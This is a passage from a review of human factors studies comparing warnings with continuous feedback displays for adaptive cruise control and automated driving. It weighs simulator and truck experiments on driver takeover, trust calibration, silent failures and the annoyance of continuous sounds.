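The case against an always-on display comes from a principle called display-by-exception, which Seppelt and Lee attribute to Palmer and Abbott (1994). It holds that a display should show information only when the automation fails and needs immediate attention, on the grounds that anything more will distract people from their main task, which in a car is driving.

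Seppelt and Lee replied that drivers learn very little from warnings. A driver who gets only warnings finds out when the ACC has failed, but not how close it came to failing at other times. With a continuous display, a driver can watch the ACC deal with gentle and hard braking, and learn which patterns come before trouble. Seppelt and Lee expected drivers with this display to notice abnormal behaviour sooner than they would with warnings. They cited a 2003 study in which Dzindolet and colleagues found that people relied on an automated aid more appropriately if they knew why it might fail. Continuous feedback on the aid's performance had a similar effect.

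A car can have both warnings and continuous feedback, so designers have to judge whether the feedback adds enough to a good warning to justify the distraction.

### How well warnings work

John Lee also led a study of warnings for drivers using ACC, *Rear-End Crash Avoidance System (RECAS) Algorithms and Alerting Strategies* (Lee, McGehee and colleagues, 2008). Sixty people drove in a large simulator that moves to reproduce the feel of braking. Four groups of 12 had an ACC that could brake at up to 0.25 g. If a collision was likely unless the driver braked hard, a warning icon appeared with a tone, a vibrating seat, a brief pulse of the brakes, or all three. A fifth group had the icon and the tone but no ACC.

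During the 35-minute drive, the researchers asked participants 62 times to press a button and count how often the digit 4 appeared in a rapid sequence. Some of these button presses also set off a traffic event, so that drivers were at least moderately distracted when it began. The ACC could handle the eight mild and four moderate events without help, but not the two severe ones. In one severe event, the lead vehicle braked at 0.7 g and slowed by about 35 mph in 2.25 seconds, while the ACC could slow the car by only about 12 mph in that time. In the other, the lead vehicle changed lanes, revealing a vehicle travelling at 20 mph.

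Drivers coped well, with only four crashes in the whole study, and no single group accounted for them. In the severe events, minimum time to collision did not differ significantly between drivers with and without ACC, or between types of warning. Drivers braked an average of 1.23 seconds after the warning when the lead vehicle braked, and 0.58 seconds after it when a slow vehicle appeared. People who got the tone, vibration and brake pulse together reacted significantly more slowly than people who got only the tone and icon.

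This is good evidence that distracted drivers can take over after a warning. It doesn't show how much the warning contributed, because no group drove with ACC but without warnings. Lee and colleagues left that group out because industry standards already called for a warning.

The ACC's own braking, which began 0.5 to 1.5 seconds before the warning, may account for part of this result. Drivers could feel the car slowing, and Lee and colleagues think this helped bring their attention back to the road. They add that fixed-base simulators, which can't reproduce the sensation, may exaggerate how hard it is to take over. Seppelt and Lee used fixed-base simulators in both 2007 and 2019, so their displays may have partly replaced a cue that drivers would feel in a real car.

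A warning can also work better than a display when the lead vehicle brakes very hard. In the 0.7 g event, the warning came 0.7 seconds after the braking began. By a rough calculation from the speeds and distances in the study, the time to collision at that moment was about 15 seconds, so the shape in the 2007 display would barely have started to grow.

The warning did not distinguish moderate events, which the ACC could handle, from severe ones. If drivers left the ACC on, the same warning came on in both. Each driver also received one false warning, set off by something like an overpass or a car in the next lane, and 57% of drivers braked in response.

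Warnings are least useful when the system cannot detect a problem. Lee and colleagues noted that an alert is easy to build for the braking limit, but that cars typically gave none for sensor failures. In a 1998 study by Stanton and Young, more than a quarter of drivers failed to intervene when a sensor failure made the ACC accelerate into the car ahead. Lee and colleagues suggested that real-time information about the sensors might be critical in such failures.

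### The 2019 experiments

In *Keeping the driver in the loop*, Seppelt and Lee made the comparison that was missing in 2007, between discrete warnings and continuous information about how close the ACC was to its limits. The study used 48 drivers in a fixed-base simulator. In the first experiment, drivers with continuous feedback relied on the ACC more appropriately, responded proactively to failures more often, and understood the system better than drivers with warnings.

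The finding about understanding matters most, because it supports Seppelt and Lee's claim that a continuous display can teach drivers something. The finding about proactive responses is also useful, since the 2007 evidence for them consisted of only 11 interventions. But the same two researchers ran both studies, using the same type of simulator.

Continuous information also differs from a warning because it is always present and reaches the driver before the ACC reaches its limit. A warning set to come on when the ACC was using most of its braking power would also arrive early, and might produce some of the same proactive takeovers. It seems less likely to produce the same improvement in understanding, because it would not show drivers how the system behaved the rest of the time.

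The second experiment compared a visual display, an auditory display and a combination of the two, and the combination performed best. Sound is useful in a car because drivers can take it in without looking away from the road. In her dissertation, *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*, Seppelt had assessed the benefits and drawbacks of giving drivers continuous visual and auditory feedback. She also used a quantitative model to predict how drivers would respond to feedback, and concluded that continuous feedback was a viable way to calibrate their trust.

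The combined display's advantage is a little surprising, because combining warnings slowed drivers down in the 2008 study. One possible explanation is that drivers who get several alerts at once have about a second to make sense of them, while drivers with continuous feedback have time to get used to how the sound and the picture fit together.

Seppelt and Lee accept part of the argument for display-by-exception. They say continuous feedback works if designers pay attention to its visual and cognitive demands, which depend on the sense it uses and how complex it is. They recommend that displays explain what the automation is doing in a given situation "rather than simply alert drivers". This rightly leaves room for warnings, because finding that continuous feedback works better than warnings doesn't show that drivers would be safe without them.

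### A confidence bar and a warning together

Gaspar, Shull and colleagues (2019), in *Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles*, tested what continuous feedback adds when every driver also gets a warning. The automation controlled both steering and speed, so the 60 participants were free to play a trivia game on a tablet, and the researchers promised them an extra $15 for a good score. The automation lost track of the lane lines eight times in a 40-minute simulator drive, and each time the car drifted out of its lane. Drivers received a request to take over on six of the eight occasions.

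Two of the three groups had a "confidence bar" on the instrument panel, showing how well the automation could currently keep its lane.

| Group | Normal driving | Five seconds before the takeover request | Takeover request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrete | Green road icon | No change | Red steering wheel icon and audio warning |
| Continuous visual | Green road icon and full green bar | A lane line disappears from the icon, and the bar shrinks and turns yellow | As above, and the bar drops to a red minimum |
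| Continuous visual and auditory | As for continuous visual | As for continuous visual, with a chime | As for continuous visual |

After the request, both groups with the bar looked up from the tablet sooner than the discrete group (p = 0.018 for the bar alone and p < 0.001 for the bar with the chime). The group with the chime also took over faster than the discrete group (p = 0.009) and the group with only the bar (p = 0.003). Gaspar and colleagues report no significant difference in takeover time between the bar alone and the discrete warning.

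They see a clear advantage for continuous feedback, but the results in the table may have another explanation. Drivers with the bar had five seconds' notice that the discrete group didn't have. The bar also had only three levels, so it stayed the same for long periods and then changed abruptly. In a related article, *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving*, Shull, Gaspar and colleagues more accurately call the feedback "3-stage". The fastest group was also the only one that heard a sound before the takeover request. A discrete warning five seconds earlier might have worked just as well.

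Even with this notice, few drivers took over before the request. Across all three groups, they did so in only 25 of the 360 cases, about 7%. Some finished a trivia question before responding to the request.

Drivers who looked up sooner did not always take over sooner. The tablet went blank 0.3 seconds before three of the six requests. Drivers then looked up faster than when the tablet stayed on, but took longer to take over (p = 0.003). Drivers with the bar also started steering slightly later than the discrete group, though not significantly. Gaspar and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have been better prepared and less inclined to grab the wheel. Less favourably, they also suggest that where drivers looked first, at the instrument panel or at the road, may have affected how soon they steered. If the bar drew their eyes to the panel, it would have created the kind of problem that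 display-by-exception is meant to avoid.

### Silent failures

The other two lane departures were silent failures, in which the automation did not detect the problem, so it issued no takeover request and the confidence bar stayed full. Only one of the 60 participants took over in time both times. If the driver did nothing, the simulator pulled the car sharply back into its lane. In 63 of the 120 silent failures, the driver looked up only after that.

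Participants seem to have overestimated how well they would do without an alert. When the researchers asked them afterwards how likely they would have been to take over without one, the average answer was 3.88 on a scale from 1 (very likely) to 7 (very unlikely).

This makes it harder to interpret what participants said about trust. Gaspar and colleagues had expected the groups with continuous feedback to trust the automation more, but the discrete group reported more trust and felt more comfortable with it. They suggest that the other two groups' trust may have been better calibrated, since the automation was imperfect. That is possible, but the bar also dropped four times when no failure followed, and these false alarms alone could have lowered trust. Better-calibrated trust should also have made people watch the road more closely, yet hardly anyone in any group caught both silent failures.

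This weakness is inherent in any display that reports the system's own estimate of its reliability. A driver who learns to depend on a full green bar may be worse off when the estimate is wrong. The fading colour in the 2007 display partly avoided the problem, because it depended on the weather and not on the ACC detecting a failure. In principle, such a cue could prepare drivers for failures the system misses, although it brought no clear benefit in 2007.

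A driver playing a game on a tablet is also likely to have more trouble noticing a silent failure than one using ACC, because an ACC driver still has to steer. But even an ACC driver looking at the road can miss a slowly shrinking gap.

### Distraction and annoyance

Showing less information does not always reduce distraction. In *Usability testing of three visual HMIs for assisted driving*, Perrier, Louw and Carsten compared three ACC displays, or human-machine interfaces (HMIs), in a low-fidelity simulator at the University of Leeds. The 23 drivers did routine tasks, such as changing the set speed or the following gap, while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at the instrument panel.

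The simplest display showed the gap inside a small ACC symbol, while the other two used a larger picture of the car and the vehicle ahead. When drivers changed the gap, they looked at the simplest display about 0.09 and 0.18 seconds longer than at the other two, and they also took longest to complete the task with it. These differences are small, and the analysis excluded trials with more than three glances or too many long ones, so we can learn little from it about when a display is most distracting. The results do suggest that layout and size matter as well as the amount of information.

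Perrier and colleagues also wanted to teach drivers about the system's limits. One of their displays had a coloured strip on the speedometer showing the range of speeds at which the ACC could operate. Drivers set the ACC to the speed limit faster with this display than with either of the others. They were slower to choose a lower speed than with one of the others, perhaps because the display with the strip did not also give the set speed as a number. The researchers call the results for their more informative speedometer mixed. The strip showed a fixed property of the ACC, so even a clear success would not have shown that drivers benefit from seeing how close the system is to its limits at a given moment. They also note that earlier studies of displays showing ACC's limits, including Seppelt and Lee's, had little influence on the cars that manufacturers sell.

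Drivers can hear a sound wherever they are looking, but sound can be harder to ignore. Bazilinskyy, Larsson and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous auditory feedback on the status of adaptive cruise control*, tried continuous sounds in a real truck on a Swedish motorway. They designed the sounds to blend with the engine and wind, hoping drivers would find them less annoying than ordinary warnings. All 23 participants worked for Volvo Trucks and held truck licences, though more than half had driven a truck no more than 1,000 km in the past year.

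One of the three sounds resembled wind and played whenever the ACC was on, changing in pitch with the truck's speed. Another was a low rumble from the side the truck was drifting towards. The third also resembled wind and grew louder as headway fell below 3.5 seconds.

Participants generally preferred a quiet cabin. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average satisfaction was −0.76 for the ACC sound, −0.28 for the lane sound and −0.08 for the headway sound. It was −0.49 with all three together, and some people could not tell the sounds apart. One compared the ACC sound to a "malfunctioning fan". Participants rated the lane sound as slightly useful on average, and one driver thought it was much better than the truck's standard lane warning.

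This does not amount to a rejection of Seppelt and Lee's approach, because the constant ACC sound conveyed only whether the system was on, not how close it was to its limits. The headway sound was closer to what Seppelt and Lee had in mind, but participants found it hard to hear, possibly because they seldom followed another vehicle closely. Bazilinskyy and colleagues also measured only what people thought of the sounds, not whether they drove better with them. Warnings were unpopular too. Of the 13 people who commented on the truck's standard systems, nine said the lane warnings were annoying or could be improved.

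Still, a driver who dislikes a sound will probably turn it off, which a participant in a simulator usually can't do. Several of the truck drivers said they would rather hear something when the ACC was off, and they saw little point in a sound that required no action. Drivers might more easily tolerate a sound that was absent during normal following and grew louder as the ACC approached its braking limit, but they would learn less from it about how the ACC handles ordinary traffic.
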